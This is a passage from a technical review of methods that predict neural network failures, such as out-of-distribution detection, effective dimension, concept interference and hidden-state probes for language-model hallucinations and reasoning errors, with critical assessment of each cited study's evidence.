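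One of their examples shows why knowing the training data perfectly isn't enough to choose the best score for detecting OOD inputs. A single feature follows a bell curve centred on 0 for ID inputs and on 2 for OOD inputs, both with a standard deviation of 1. Distance from 0 is the natural score for someone who has seen only the training data, and its AUROC is 0.86. Ranking inputs by the feature's value gives 0.92, because it doesn't flag ID inputs far below 0. But no one could tell from the training data that OOD inputs would tend to have higher values.

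The same thing happened with real features. As Li and colleagues gradually replaced the covariance matrix of ResNet-50 features with one that treats all directions equally, the Gaussian model fit ImageNet less well but detected ImageNet-OOD better. Kamoi and Kobayashi had found the opposite on CIFAR-10, where rescaling the directions helped. Both results make sense if the directions useful for detection depend on the network and the OOD inputs.

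*Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) found a similar gap in 19 tests with documents, text and images. Its features described how a representation changed when parts of the network were switched off. A linear classifier trained with OOD labels separated OOD inputs from in-distribution ones with an AUROC of 0.87 to 1.00, and detectors without those labels did not close the gap. In the hardest test, which used posts from a newsgroup about Mac hardware, the detectors scored 0.51 to 0.60 and the linear classifier scored 0.88.

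A poor result can also come from a mistake in the benchmark. Balachandran began with a document test in which Mahalanobis distance detected "OOD" memos with an AUROC of only 0.56. The network had trained on memos, so they were not OOD and the detector should not have flagged them. After Balachandran removed them from the training data and retrained the network, the AUROC rose to 0.94. A check of 24 standard pairs of image collections found no sign that this kind of leak is common.

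### Do combined scores or larger networks help?

OOD detection can be useful without catching every unfamiliar input. Detectors identify many of them, as the earlier results on textures and house numbers show, and a method that fails to spot dogs among cats may still detect a broken camera. Li and colleagues' experiments show that these detectors do have blind spots. They also tested whether several popular remedies remove them.

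Combining distance and confidence might help, because the two could fail on different inputs. Li and colleagues added a normalised Mahalanobis score to a normalised MSP. The sum beat both scores on textures for some networks but had no clear advantage on wildlife or ImageNet-OOD. ViM, a more elaborate combination, was also inconsistent. If a dog's representation matches a cat's, the logits match too, so combining the scores does not help.

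*From Misclassifications to Outliers* reaches a similar conclusion with separate thresholds for the two scores. Adding an OOD score to the MSP helped substantially on far-OOD collections and only marginally on near-OOD ones. Its main measure also uses the pair of thresholds that works best on the test data. Part of the benefit is therefore guaranteed, because either threshold can be set to accept everything, so two can never do worse than one by this measure.

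Combined scores have had mixed results in detecting errors on known classes. Shin and Kim's combination matched or beat the MSP in 382 of 385 tests, although the gains were small where the MSP already worked well. Gogulapati's combination of distance, MSP and entropy did worse than the MSP alone (AUROC 0.88 versus 0.92). One difference is that Shin and Kim first removed the part of the representation that mostly repeats the MSP.

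Larger networks trained on more varied data detect OOD inputs better because their training leads them to learn more features. In Li and colleagues' tests, the FPR95 of the MSP on ImageNet-OOD fell from 77% for a ResNet-50 to 56% for ViT-G/14, a very large vision transformer pretrained on images from the internet. But even with ViT-G/14's features, the linear classifier trained on OOD examples had an error above 5%, and the best ordinary detector did worse.

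Some of the improvement from pretraining may come from an easier test. ImageNet-OOD takes its images from ImageNet-21k, so networks pretrained on that collection had already learned about the supposedly new classes. Li and colleagues found a sudden jump in detection among these networks.

Another remedy, outlier exposure, trains the network to make low-confidence predictions on a chosen set of OOD images. It improved detection of most new-class collections but not of handwritten digits, which look very different from the images used in training. It also reduced accuracy by over 10% on images with a changed appearance but a known class, such as drawings of cats.

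Adding a "something else" class has a similar weakness. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "something else". It rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but failed to reject hamsters and mice.

Measuring epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of data, doesn't solve the problem either. With enough training data, a network can become certain about how to separate aeroplanes, dogs and trucks, but new classes will still exist. When Li and colleagues gave such a model more ID data, its OOD detection got worse. Jaeger and colleagues had also found that a standard measure of epistemic uncertainty was no better under distribution shift than one meant to capture noise in the data.

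Li and colleagues recommend first deciding whether a system should handle a shift, such as scans from a different hospital, or report it, because remedies like outlier exposure can improve one ability while worsening the other.

### Predicting errors from several layers

Earlier layers retain information that the penultimate layer may have lost, so they might contain signs of error that the methods above miss. In *Detecting Neural Network Failures Through Spectral Analysis of Internal Activations*, Arunan (2026) tested this on a ResNet-50 that classified CIFAR-10 with 94% accuracy. Arunan's detector summarised the activations at five depths by their frequency content, patterns at several scales and simple statistics such as variance. A small recurrent network processed the five summaries in order and estimated the chance of an error. It learned from the classifier's natural mistakes, and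 later also from shifted and adversarial images.

The detector's AUROC for natural mistakes was 0.96, 0.91 and 0.50 over three training runs, an average of 0.79. Maximum softmax probability (MSP) scored 0.51 and Mahalanobis distance 0.33, so the detector appears to be a large improvement, although one of the three runs did no better than guessing.

However, the MSP result differs greatly from those in other studies. On CIFAR-10, the MSP had an AUROC of 0.92 in Gogulapati's test, 0.93 in Hendrycks and Gimpel's and 0.94 in Jaeger and colleagues'. A score near 0.5 suggests a problem with the evaluation, and the detector's average of 0.79 is well below what the MSP normally achieves.

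Arunan also trained and tested the detector on mistakes from the validation set, without describing a separate split. If the same images appeared in both training and testing, the detector may partly have memorised them.

The proposed explanation also has only weak support. Arunan suggests that frequency content changes more between layers when the network is about to make a mistake. The average change was 1.9% larger for wrong answers, which alone would give an AUROC of only about 0.55. Removing the frequency features from the detector raised its AUROC from 0.91 to 0.96 in one run. The full detector scored 0.52 on a ResNet-18. A convincing test would need new images, more training runs and an MSP baseline that performs as well as it does elsewhere.

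## Can the geometry of training data alone warn of later failure?

Measurements on in-distribution (ID) data can help predict which of several similar networks has features that will work badly for new classes, but they do not predict how well a network performs on blurred or noisy images. Most of the evidence is correlations across networks that also differ in other ways.

The detectors described so far score one input at a time. The measures in this section mostly give a whole network a single score, before anyone has seen an unfamiliar input. Jiang and colleagues did this with margins to predict accuracy on ordinary test data, and Janiak and colleagues used ID geometry to predict how well a detector would work. The measures here are meant to predict how well the network will perform after a shift.

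### Effective dimension

A network with 512 features may produce representations that vary along only a few directions. Effective dimension, also called the participation ratio, estimates how many directions contain much of the variation:

D = (λ₁ + … + λ_d)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_d²)

The λ_i are the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, which are the variances along the data's main directions. Suppose three directions have a total variance of 12. If the variances are 4, 4 and 4, the effective dimension is 144/48 = 3. If they are 10, 1 and 1, it is 144/102, or about 1.4, because most of the variance lies along one direction. Intrinsic dimension can be lower, since it describes the data locally. Points spread evenly around a circle have an intrinsic dimension of 1 and an effective dimension of 2.

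The effective dimension depends on which points go into the covariance matrix. Some researchers compute the matrix separately for each class manifold, the cloud of representations that the network gives to one class. Others pool all the classes, which mixes the spread within classes with the spread between them. If ten classes shrank to ten points, all the same distance apart, the pooled effective dimension would be 9, even though no class would have any spread.

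### Compressed classes and new tasks

Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, looked for properties of class manifolds that predict how useful a network's features will be for new classes. They use a version of effective dimension that gives more weight to the points that matter most for separating the classes. It is one of three quantities in a formula for how easy the classes are to separate:

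N_crit = P · D / (Ψ · (1 + 1/R²))

P is the number of classes, D is the effective dimension, and R is the radius, which measures a class's spread relative to its centre's distance from the origin. N_crit is the smallest number of dimensions in which a flat boundary can still separate the classes at least half the time after a random projection. Ψ, the utility, runs from 0 to 1. It is low when the network has compressed its classes more than separating them required, and it approaches 0 if every class shrinks to a point.

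With two classes, D = 10, R = 1 and Ψ = 0.9, N_crit is about 11. Halving D to 5 halves N_crit to about 5.6. A low effective dimension therefore makes the known classes easier to separate, so it might seem like a good sign.

Chou and colleagues tested this by training networks of several designs from scratch on CIFAR-10. For each combination of design and optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts the weights), they used four learning rates, four strengths of weight decay (which discourages large weights) and three random seeds, for a total of 48 training runs. All the networks had training accuracy above 99% and test accuracy between 88% and 95%. They then froze each network, trained a new final layer on CIFAR-100, which has different classes, and measured accuracy on CIFAR-100 test images.

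Networks with a higher effective dimension and utility did better on the new classes. The table, drawn from a conference poster by Chou and colleagues, shows correlations with accuracy on the new classes for five designs trained with the same optimiser. A correlation of 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship.

| Network | ID test accuracy | Effective dimension |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
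| VGG-19 | 0.41 | 0.79 |
| MobileNet | 0.12 | 0.94 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.51 | 0.70 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.45 | 0.95 |

Across all 16 combinations of network, optimiser and new dataset, the correlation for effective dimension was between 0.62 and 0.95. For ID test accuracy, it ranged from −0.96 to 0.76, so in some cases the networks that did best on CIFAR-10 had the worst features for new classes.

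One sentence on the poster almost certainly reverses the relationship by mistake, stating that larger effective dimension and utility indicate failure. The poster's plots show that both measures correlate positively with accuracy, and its discussion attributes failure to "overcompression". The full paper and an earlier version of the work, *Finding Fingerprints of Out-Of-Distribution Failures from In-Distribution Geometry*, also link poor results on new classes to more compressed class manifolds.

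Chou and colleagues hypothesise that heavily compressed features are too specialised, though they say this idea still needs a firmer theoretical basis. It fits the earlier example of a network that learned to recognise furry animals but not the shape of a snout. If a network maps every cat to nearly the same point, it has discarded the differences between cats, some of which might have helped with a new task.

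These tests gave each network a new final layer and labelled examples of the new classes, then measured how much useful information its features contained. "Failure" here therefore means less useful features, rather than wrong answers to unfamiliar inputs. When Chou and colleagues tested the original networks on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, ID test accuracy was the best predictor, and the link with compression disappeared. Untrained networks also have a high effective dimension but generalise poorly, so the comparison makes sense only between trained networks with similar ID accuracy.

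The 48 runs for each design share their training data and differ mainly in two settings, learning rate and weight decay. Either setting could compress the classes and, separately, make the features worse for new tasks.

### Choosing between pretrained networks

PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, offers two sets of trained weights for many image classifiers. The newer set, v2, is more accurate on ImageNet. For 20 such pairs, Chou and colleagues then used their measures to predict which version would do better on nine other datasets, including images of flowers, cars, aircraft and skin lesions. They made a prediction only if one version had both a clearly higher effective dimension and a clearly higher utility. The table shows accuracy on ImageNet and two of the other datasets for three of the pairs.

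| Network | Weights | Effective dimension | ImageNet | Cars | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RegNet X (1.6GF) | v1 | 11.35 | 77.0% | 54.0% | 40.4% |
| RegNet X (1.6GF) | v2 | 9.19 | 79.7% | 40.5% | 23.0% |
| Wide ResNet-50 | v1 | 9.19 | 78.5% | 42.3% | 27.6% |
| Wide ResNet-50 | v2 | 10.59 | 81.6% | 47.5% | 28.0% |
| ViT-H/14 | v1 | 9.89 | 85.7% | 85.5% | 46.9% |
| ViT-H/14 | v2 | 8.32 | 88.6% | 88.9% | 55.2% |

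The rule worked well for the first two networks and badly for the third, a large vision transformer, where it was right on only one of the nine datasets. Overall, it was right in 92 of 126 comparisons (73%). Chou and colleagues report that choosing the version with the higher ImageNet accuracy was right only 37% of the time.

That baseline makes the rule look better than it is. The 126 comparisons come from 14 pairs of networks, and in 13 of them the rule picked v1. Someone who always picked v1, without measuring anything, would have been right in 85 of the 126 comparisons, or 67%. The whole advantage of the geometric rule over this one comes from Wide ResNet-50, the only pair for which it picked v2. (The 37% also seems to come from all 20 pairs, including those for which the rule made no prediction.)

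The 14 pairs are not independent tests, because eight of them are RegNets, a single family of designs. The v1 and v2 weights came from different training recipes, so something in the newer recipes may have both compressed the classes and made the features less useful elsewhere. In that case, effective dimension could still help someone choose between networks, but increasing it might not improve them.

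The advantage also faded when Chou and colleagues fine-tuned every layer on flowers or cars. The two versions eventually reached similar accuracy, although v1 sometimes learned faster at first.

### Effective dimension across 52 classifiers

*On the Relationship Between Representation Geometry and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (Yadav, 2026) compared 52 ImageNet classifiers from 13 architecture families, pooling all the classes to compute effective dimension. More accurate classifiers tended to have a higher effective dimension in their final representation, with a correlation of 0.50 on ImageNet and 0.64 on CIFAR-10.

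Larger networks are often more accurate, so Yadav also calculated partial correlations, which compare how far each network's effective dimension and accuracy are from what its number of parameters would predict. The partial correlations were higher, at 0.67 and 0.75. But they controlled only for the number of parameters, and designs also differ in their training recipes and in their number of features, which sets an upper limit on effective dimension. The 52 networks also come from 13 families, so they provide far fewer than 52 independent cases.

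The relationship reversed in language models. Yadav fine-tuned eight text encoders, such as BERT, to classify film reviews as positive or negative. The more accurate encoders had a lower effective dimension, with a correlation of −0.96. Four of the encoders showed the same pattern on a three-class task.

The number of classes may explain this. Perfectly compact, equally spaced classes have a pooled effective dimension of one less than the number of classes, which is 1 for positive and negative reviews and 999 for ImageNet. Better review classifiers were closer to 1, with the best at 1.27 and the worst at 4.43. An ImageNet classifier with a few hundred or a few thousand features probably starts far below 999, so better separation would raise its effective dimension. If this is right, the pooled measure partly reflects how well a network separates the classes it was trained on, and is little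 help in predicting how it will handle a shift.

Yadav also reports that the "compression" of 15 larger language models, including GPT-2 and Qwen models, correlated with the quality of their representations (r = 0.69). Compression here is

C = log(D_last / D_first)

where D_first and D_last are the effective dimensions at the first and last layers. The measure of quality was D_last, which is part of the formula for C, so some correlation is to be expected. Yadav did not measure these models' accuracy.

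### Does changing the geometry change performance?

Yadav tested whether effective dimension affects performance by adding random noise to the penultimate-layer activations of three CIFAR-10 classifiers. The noise raised effective dimension and lowered accuracy, and Yadav concluded that the relationship is causal.

However, noise damages the features directly, so it could lower accuracy regardless of how it changed the effective dimension. The effects also varied widely between models. In a ResNet-18, effective dimension rose from 9.8 to 229 and accuracy fell by only 1.5 points, while in a DenseNet-121 it rose by 666 and accuracy fell by 76 points. Across the 52 ImageNet classifiers, by contrast, a higher effective dimension went with higher accuracy.

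Yadav also lowered effective dimension by keeping only the main directions of variation. Keeping nine directions changed accuracy by at most 0.15 points in any of the three networks, while keeping eight lowered it by 2 to 3 points. Nine directions were also enough for Kamoi and Kobayashi's ten-class network. Neither result shows that a lower or higher effective dimension is better.

Changing the geometry during training is a more informative test. In *Collapse-Aware Regularization for Reliable Reasoning Under Distribution Shift*, Vo and Nguyen (2026) studied representation collapse in transformers, the design behind most language models. Collapse means that a network's representations lose variety. Vo and Nguyen measured it in two ways:

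- Effective rank is another estimate of how many directions the representations use. It falls when a few directions dominate.
- Average cosine alignment measures how similar the directions of different representations are. It is 1 if they all point the same way.

They combined the two into a score that needs only ID validation data. Across four reasoning benchmarks and three transformers, this score correlated with errors after a shift more strongly than validation loss or standard confidence scores did. The shifts included harder problems and unfamiliar templates or rules. Using the score to choose among saved versions of a model improved performance after a shift, with little loss on ordinary problems.

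Vo and Nguyen then added a penalty for collapse to the training objective. Average performance after a shift improved for every combination of dataset and transformer they tested. This is better evidence of a causal link than a correlation across trained networks, although the penalty could have helped for reasons other than reducing collapse.

Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Seq-VCR*, also trained transformers to avoid collapse, this time at the intermediate layers. On multiplication of two five-digit numbers, their method got 99.5% of answers exactly right, while other models of the same size got none right. That result was not due to preventing collapse alone, because the method also used "pause tokens", meaningless extra symbols that give a model more steps of computation before it answers.

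Collapse and failure do not always occur together. *Rank Collapse Is Recoverable, Growing |Q| Is Not* (2026) studied networks that estimate how much reward a simulated robot's actions will earn. These networks sometimes diverge, meaning their estimates grow out of control. In the settings where at least half the runs diverged, the networks had also collapsed. But networks for one robot, HalfCheetah, collapsed without diverging, and one run for another robot, Hopper, diverged in a setting that did not count as collapsed. In 204 of 234 runs, effective rank was highest before training, so a fall from the peak can be part of ordinary learning.

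### Interference between concepts

Geometry can also help predict which questions a particular model will get wrong before anyone asks them. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Adversarial Concept Search* for questions that combine two facts, such as what year the writer of *1984* was born. A model may correctly answer who wrote *1984* and when George Orwell was born but still get the combined question wrong.

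Their explanation starts from the idea that language models represent more concepts than they have dimensions, so the directions for different concepts can't all be at right angles. If a question uses two concepts with similar directions, each may distort the model's reading of the other. Lu and colleagues call this compositional interference. For two concepts with directions a and b, their measure is

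CI = ½ · |cos(a, b)|

It is 0 if the directions are at right angles, 0.25 if they are 60 degrees apart and 0.5 if they lie along the same line.

Lu and colleagues calculated it by giving the model each single-step question separately and recording its activations at the last token (the last piece of text). They subtracted the average activations for that type of question, then measured the angle between the two results. They tested three language models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and kept only questions whose two steps the model could answer separately.

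For Llama-3.2-3B, grouping questions by their interference score gave a strong correlation of −0.855 between interference and accuracy. But grouping averages out the differences between questions within a group. Across individual questions, the correlation was only −0.21, so interference explained about 4% of the variation in whether the answer was right.

Ranking questions by interference still identified failures better than chance. The area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the average share of failures among the questions ranked most likely to fail, was 0.873. A random ranking would score 0.784, because the model failed 78.4% of the questions.

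The result depends heavily on subtracting the averages. Without that step, the question-by-question correlation changed from −0.21 to +0.18, and the ranking did slightly worse than chance. Lu and colleagues explain that question types differ in their typical angles and difficulty. Within each type, more interference went with more errors, but pooling the types hid this pattern. They identified the types by looking at plots of the representations, so anyone using the method on a new task would have to make a similar judgement.

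They found a similar pattern when models recalled facts in ten languages. For Llama-3.2-3B, the correlation between interference and correct answers ranged from −0.29 in Dutch to −0.08 in Chinese.

Interference could just reflect which concepts are rare in the training data. Lu and colleagues could not check this for the large models, so they trained small transformers on SCAN, an artificial language of commands such as "jump twice", where they knew all the training data. In 11 of 13 settings, interference correlated more strongly with errors than word frequency or co-occurrence did. It also usually predicted errors among commands with the same number of concepts, so command length does not fully explain the link.

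They also trained many copies of one SCAN model on the same data with different random seeds, and kept the 75 that still made enough mistakes to study. For each copy, they ranked all 75 sets of interference scores by how well they predicted that copy's errors. If the scores reflected only the training data, a copy's own scores would have an average rank of 38, where 75 is best. The actual average was 42. The difference is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.008), but it is small, so most of what the scores predicted was common to all the copies.

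## Do language-model errors leave the same geometric signs?

Only some language-model errors leave the same geometric signs. Distance from familiar text can reveal an unusual prompt, but by itself it is a poor guide to whether the model's answer is wrong. Small classifiers trained on labelled right and wrong answers usually do better, although they often get much worse when the subject, language or kind of task changes.

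Most of the evidence comes from open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, because researchers need access to a model's internal activations. There is little direct evidence about the largest models.

### What changes when the output is text

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each layer computes a representation of each token, usually called a hidden state. Llama 3.1 8B, a widely used open model, has 32 layers, so a 100-token answer produces 3,200 hidden states of 4,096 numbers each. A researcher therefore has to pick a layer and then either pick a token or average over several, whereas an image classifier has one obvious point to measure for each image.

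Language models also have no fixed classes of answer. The model chooses each token from a fixed list, using logits and a softmax, but the same answer can be written in different tokens. "Paris" and "The French capital is Paris" are both right, and the model may give them very different probabilities. A low probability may therefore mean only that the text had several good continuations. Researchers also have to decide which answers count as wrong, and they use exact matching, a similarity score or another language model, all of which make mistakes.

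Distance from the training data is also hard to measure for language models. *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models* (Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues, 2025) points out that a general-purpose model's training data is extremely large and usually secret. Even with full access, distance from that data might not help much, because the model may do badly on some of the tasks it trained on. Researchers therefore measure distance from a reference set they choose, such as a few thousand answers they know are right. Choosing a different set can change which answers look suspicious, even though the model is the same.

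There are two main ways to detect errors from hidden states. Unsupervised deviation measures how far a hidden state lies from the reference set, and needs no examples of failure. A supervised probe is a small classifier that learns a boundary between right and wrong answers from labelled examples of both. Deviation could in principle catch unexpected kinds of failure, but it also flags states that are unusual but harmless. A probe can learn to ignore those states, but the only errors it learns from are the ones in its training examples.

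### Mahalanobis distance for generated text

Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022) could still use real training data as the reference in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, because they had fine-tuned their model on one collection of BBC news articles with short summaries. They averaged the last-layer hidden states over each summary's tokens and fitted a Gaussian to these averages for 10,000 training examples. They then used relative Mahalanobis distance, fitting the background Gaussian to summaries the model wrote for general web text.

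They compared this with perplexity, a standard measure of a language model's uncertainty:

perplexity = exp(−(log p₁ + … + log p_T) / T)

where p_t is the probability that the model gave to token t of its output. The table shows the AUROC of each score for telling other texts from BBC articles.

| Texts | Perplexity | Relative Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| CNN and Daily Mail articles | 0.42 | 0.96 |
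| Articles from 38 news publications | 0.67 | 0.96 |
| Forum discussions | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| Casual chats | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Reddit stories | 0.91 | 1.00 |

The method also worked well on most translation tests, but its AUROC was below 0.4 on legal texts. Those texts shared more of their individual words with the training data than any other test collection did, so they may have looked like training data.

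Unfamiliar inputs caused bad outputs in this case. For CNN articles, the summary was often just "All images are copyrighted". When Ren and colleagues used the scores to decide which outputs to keep, perplexity was a reasonable guide on familiar inputs, but on shifted inputs it worked much better when combined with the distance score.

The same approach mostly fails on general-purpose models. Vazhentsev and colleagues tested it on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, using eleven datasets. They used the prediction rejection ratio, which measures how much the average quality of the remaining answers improves as the answers scored most suspicious are discarded. It is 0 for discarding answers at random and 1 for discarding them in the best possible order. When they averaged hidden states over the whole answer before measuring distance, the ratio was close to zero or negative on most datasets. The exception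 was GSM8k, a set of school maths problems, and even there distance did no better than sequence probability, the probability the model gave to its whole answer.

They got much better results by measuring each token's distance separately and then averaging. Building the reference set only from good answers also helped, raising the ratio by 0.2 to 0.3 on two datasets, as did using middle layers instead of the last one. Finally, they trained a linear regression to predict an answer's quality from its distances at every layer, which makes the method a supervised probe with distances as inputs.

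The next table shows prediction rejection ratios for Llama 3.1 8B, using relative Mahalanobis distance.

| Dataset | Sequence probability | Regression on distances | Regression on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 0.69 | 0.39 | 0.70 |
| SciQ (science) | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| GSM8k (school maths) | 0.38 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exams) | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.82 |

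Distance clearly added information on maths and exam questions. On trivia, sequence probability did nearly all the work.

Each of these regressions was trained on the same dataset it was tested on. When Vazhentsev and colleagues trained them on other datasets instead, the combined score's ratio on TruthfulQA fell from 0.35 to 0.12, well below the 0.28 for sequence probability. On medical questions it fell from 0.58 to 0.30, compared with 0.36 for sequence probability. Another way of combining the two scores did better in this test, roughly matching sequence probability on chat summaries, medical questions and TruthfulQA, and beating it on SciQ and MMLU.

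*Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) also uses Mahalanobis distance as an input to a trained model. It measures each token's distance to the features of correct predictions and to those of incorrect ones, then combines both distances with the language model's confidence.

### Questions with no answer

Du (2026), in *Geometric Deviation as an Unsupervised Pre-Generation Reliability Signal*, tested a simple form of deviation that, like the interference score of Lu and colleagues, is available before the model starts to answer. It averages the last-layer hidden states over all the tokens in a prompt and subtracts the mean over all prompts. The score is then

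1 − cos θ

where θ is the angle between the prompt's representation and the average representation of answerable prompts of the same form.

The prompts came in pairs that differed in one element, which made one prompt answerable and the other unanswerable, such as "What is the 6th Fibonacci number?" and "What is the last Fibonacci number?" One factual pair was about the capital of France now and in 2050, and one code pair was about the largest element of a non-empty and an empty Python list. The table shows how well the score separated answerable from unanswerable prompts in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

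| Form | Pairs | Llama 3.1 | Qwen 2.5 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 50 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| Code | 30 | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Facts | 10 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.71 |

The difference in distance was statistically significant for all three models on maths, only for Qwen on code, and for none of them on facts. The AUROCs for facts are above chance but probably too high, because Du calculated the average from the same answerable prompts that were then scored, which brings the average closer to those prompts. Only the significance test corrects for this. With only ten pairs, though, that test could easily have missed a modest effect.

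Geometry mainly reflected the form of the task. Maths, factual and code prompts occupied different regions, and 19 of the 50 unanswerable maths prompts were closer to the factual prompts than to the maths prompts in all three models. One of the 19 was a request to multiply 17 by the current number of moons of Jupiter, which is a maths question that contains a factual one and does have an answer. The score may have reflected this mixture of forms instead of a missing answer. Du acknowledges that the unanswerable maths and code prompts may simply have had unusual wording. The gap was widest in layers 2 to 5, which would fit that explanation because representations in early layers are still close to the input words.

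A model can also respond correctly to an unanswerable question. Two of the most unusual prompts asked for the prime after the largest prime and for the value of π for a square. Qwen correctly replied that these were undefined, while Llama made up answers. Both models made up answers to 10 of the 20 prompts whose responses Du checked by hand. On maths, asking a model the same question five times and looking for disagreement worked worse than distance, with AUROCs of 0.30 to 0.62, because the models often repeated the same invented answer.

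A follow-up, *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (2026), reports a similar gap in models with up to 70 billion parameters. Their hidden states contained a signal that a maths or code question was unanswerable, but the models answered anyway. Changing the activations along the direction of that signal changed how the models responded to invalid questions.

### Learning a direction from right and wrong answers

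Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, used about the simplest possible probe. They gave a model a question followed by one candidate answer, and recorded the hidden state of the last token about two thirds of the way through the layers. For each of fifty questions, they subtracted the average hidden state for the wrong answers from the hidden state for the right one. The average of the fifty differences is a direction d, and a new answer's score is the dot product

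d · h(question, answer)

The comparison with wrong answers is essential. Suppose the hidden state is at (0, 0) with no answer, (10, 1) with a right answer and (10, −1) with a wrong one. The direction from no answer to the right answer is (10, 1). Scoring each state by its dot product with this direction gives the right answer 101 and the wrong one 99, and nearly all of each score comes from the presence of an answer. The direction from wrong to right is (0, 2), which gives the right answer 2 and the wrong one −2.

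Real models behaved the same way. On multiple-choice science questions, Gemma-2-2B was right 44% of the time when it picked the most probable answer. Using the direction from no answer to right answers lowered this to 28%, while using the direction from wrong to right answers raised it to 67%. Judging answers one at a time is harder, and on that task this second direction had an AUROC of 0.69, compared with 0.58 for the answer's log-probability.

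The direction worked on similar exam subjects but not on TruthfulQA. When Armstrong and colleagues calculated separate directions for science questions, biology exams and TruthfulQA, these directions were nearly at right angles to each other in two of the three models they compared. Noise may have exaggerated the differences, since even two estimates of the same direction from fifty examples each would not line up perfectly. The paper also appears under the title *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not*, so its conclusions may have become more cautious.

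Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2025) found in *Language Models Know More Than They Show* that truthfulness probes transfer between tasks that need similar skills, but not to all tasks. If errors don't share a single direction across tasks, a monitor needs labelled errors from every kind of task people will use the model for.

### Finding the step where reasoning fails

Reasoning models write out long chains of steps before they answer, and a useful monitor would show where the reasoning went wrong. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, using hard maths problems and two Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters.

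They first needed to know which step caused each failure. At every second step of a failed attempt, they had the model continue from that point several times and counted how often it reached the right answer. This let them sort the failures into three kinds:

- The problem was too hard, so the success rate was never above 10%.
- The attempt could still have succeeded at every point they checked, but it happened to end badly.
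- One step spoiled the attempt. The success rate was above 10% before that step and never recovered afterwards, as when a sign error ruins a sound approach.

A probe trained to predict from the hidden states whether the final answer was right had an AUROC of 0.81 for both models. But a classifier did almost as well without the hidden states, with 0.78 for the smaller model and 0.77 for the larger. It used eleven features of the text, such as sentence length and how often the model checked its work or backtracked. Subhnil and colleagues had decided in advance that only an advantage of at least 0.05 would count as evidence that a probe was using information in the hidden states, and this probe's advantage was smaller than that for both models.

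The probe was worst at detecting spoiled attempts. In the larger model, it assigned at least a 50% probability of being correct to 81% of them, compared with 47% of the attempts that could still have succeeded. A probe trained differently on the same hidden states rated the spoiled attempts less likely to be correct than the others. The errors a probe misses therefore depend on its training as well as on what the hidden states contain.

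Finding the fatal step was harder still. The step usually came late, with a median position 70% to 75% of the way through, so the baseline is a simple rule that always guesses a late step. A probe trained on the 4-billion-parameter model to find the step did not beat this baseline in any of ten runs. An average of several probes beat it under one of two training settings, which suggests that the hidden states contain some relevant information. The labels are noisy because each success rate came from only 4 to 16 continuations.

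Unsupervised distance did no better. Subhnil and colleagues measured how far each step's hidden state was from those in successful attempts at the same problem. Across 76 spoiled attempts, this distance identified the fatal step at roughly chance level (AUROC of about 0.5) at every layer they tested.

### Transfer between languages

A hallucination is a fluent statement that is false or unsupported by the model's sources. In *CrossHallu*, Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman (2026) asked whether a detector trained on hallucinations in one language works in another. They gave six models the TruthfulQA questions in English and in Arabic translation and used GPT-4o to judge the answers. The detector's inputs were token probabilities and measures of how hidden states and attention (how strongly each token draws on earlier ones) changed between layers.

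| Model | English test, trained on English | English test, trained on Arabic | Arabic test, trained on Arabic | Arabic test, trained on English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya | 0.83 | 0.57 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Ministral | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Allam | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.51 |
| Silma | 0.70 | 0.44 | 0.79 | 0.43 |

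For Phi-4-mini, the language of the training examples hardly mattered. For Silma, a model optimised for Arabic, changing the language made the detector worse than guessing, so it tended to rate right answers as more suspicious than wrong ones. A user could not have foreseen this from the same-language results, because Silma had some of the best scores in Arabic.

Alansari and colleagues also rescaled the features separately for each language, using the whole test set, which helped the transfer results. A monitor in a new language would need a batch of answers before it could rescale features the same way.

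They also tested transfer to HalluScore, a different set of Arabic questions. For four of the six models, a detector trained on the Arabic TruthfulQA questions did better on HalluScore than one trained on HalluScore itself. HalluScore contains very few right answers to learn from, which weakens this result. Phi-4-mini's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, is exactly what a detector would get by calling every answer a hallucination if 197 of the 206 test answers were wrong. That would leave nine right answers, too few for a reliable AUROC.

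### Using a second model's hidden states

A probe normally needs the hidden states of the model that wrote the answer, which companies with closed models don't share. In *Grounding Probes*, Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) instead gave the finished answer to a second, open model, which they call the observer. Their task was to check whether an answer is grounded, meaning that the documents supplied with the question support it.

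The observer processes the documents, the question and the answer but generates no text. The probe averages the observer's hidden states over the answer's tokens at a middle layer, keeps the 512 main directions of variation and applies logistic regression. Rathmayr and colleagues trained it on 15,090 labelled answers from RAGTruth, which contains answers by six language models. Limiting the number of directions, or otherwise constraining the regression, was important to reduce overfitting. With the largest observer and no such constraint, the AUROC was almost 1 on the training answers but only 0.80 on new ones.

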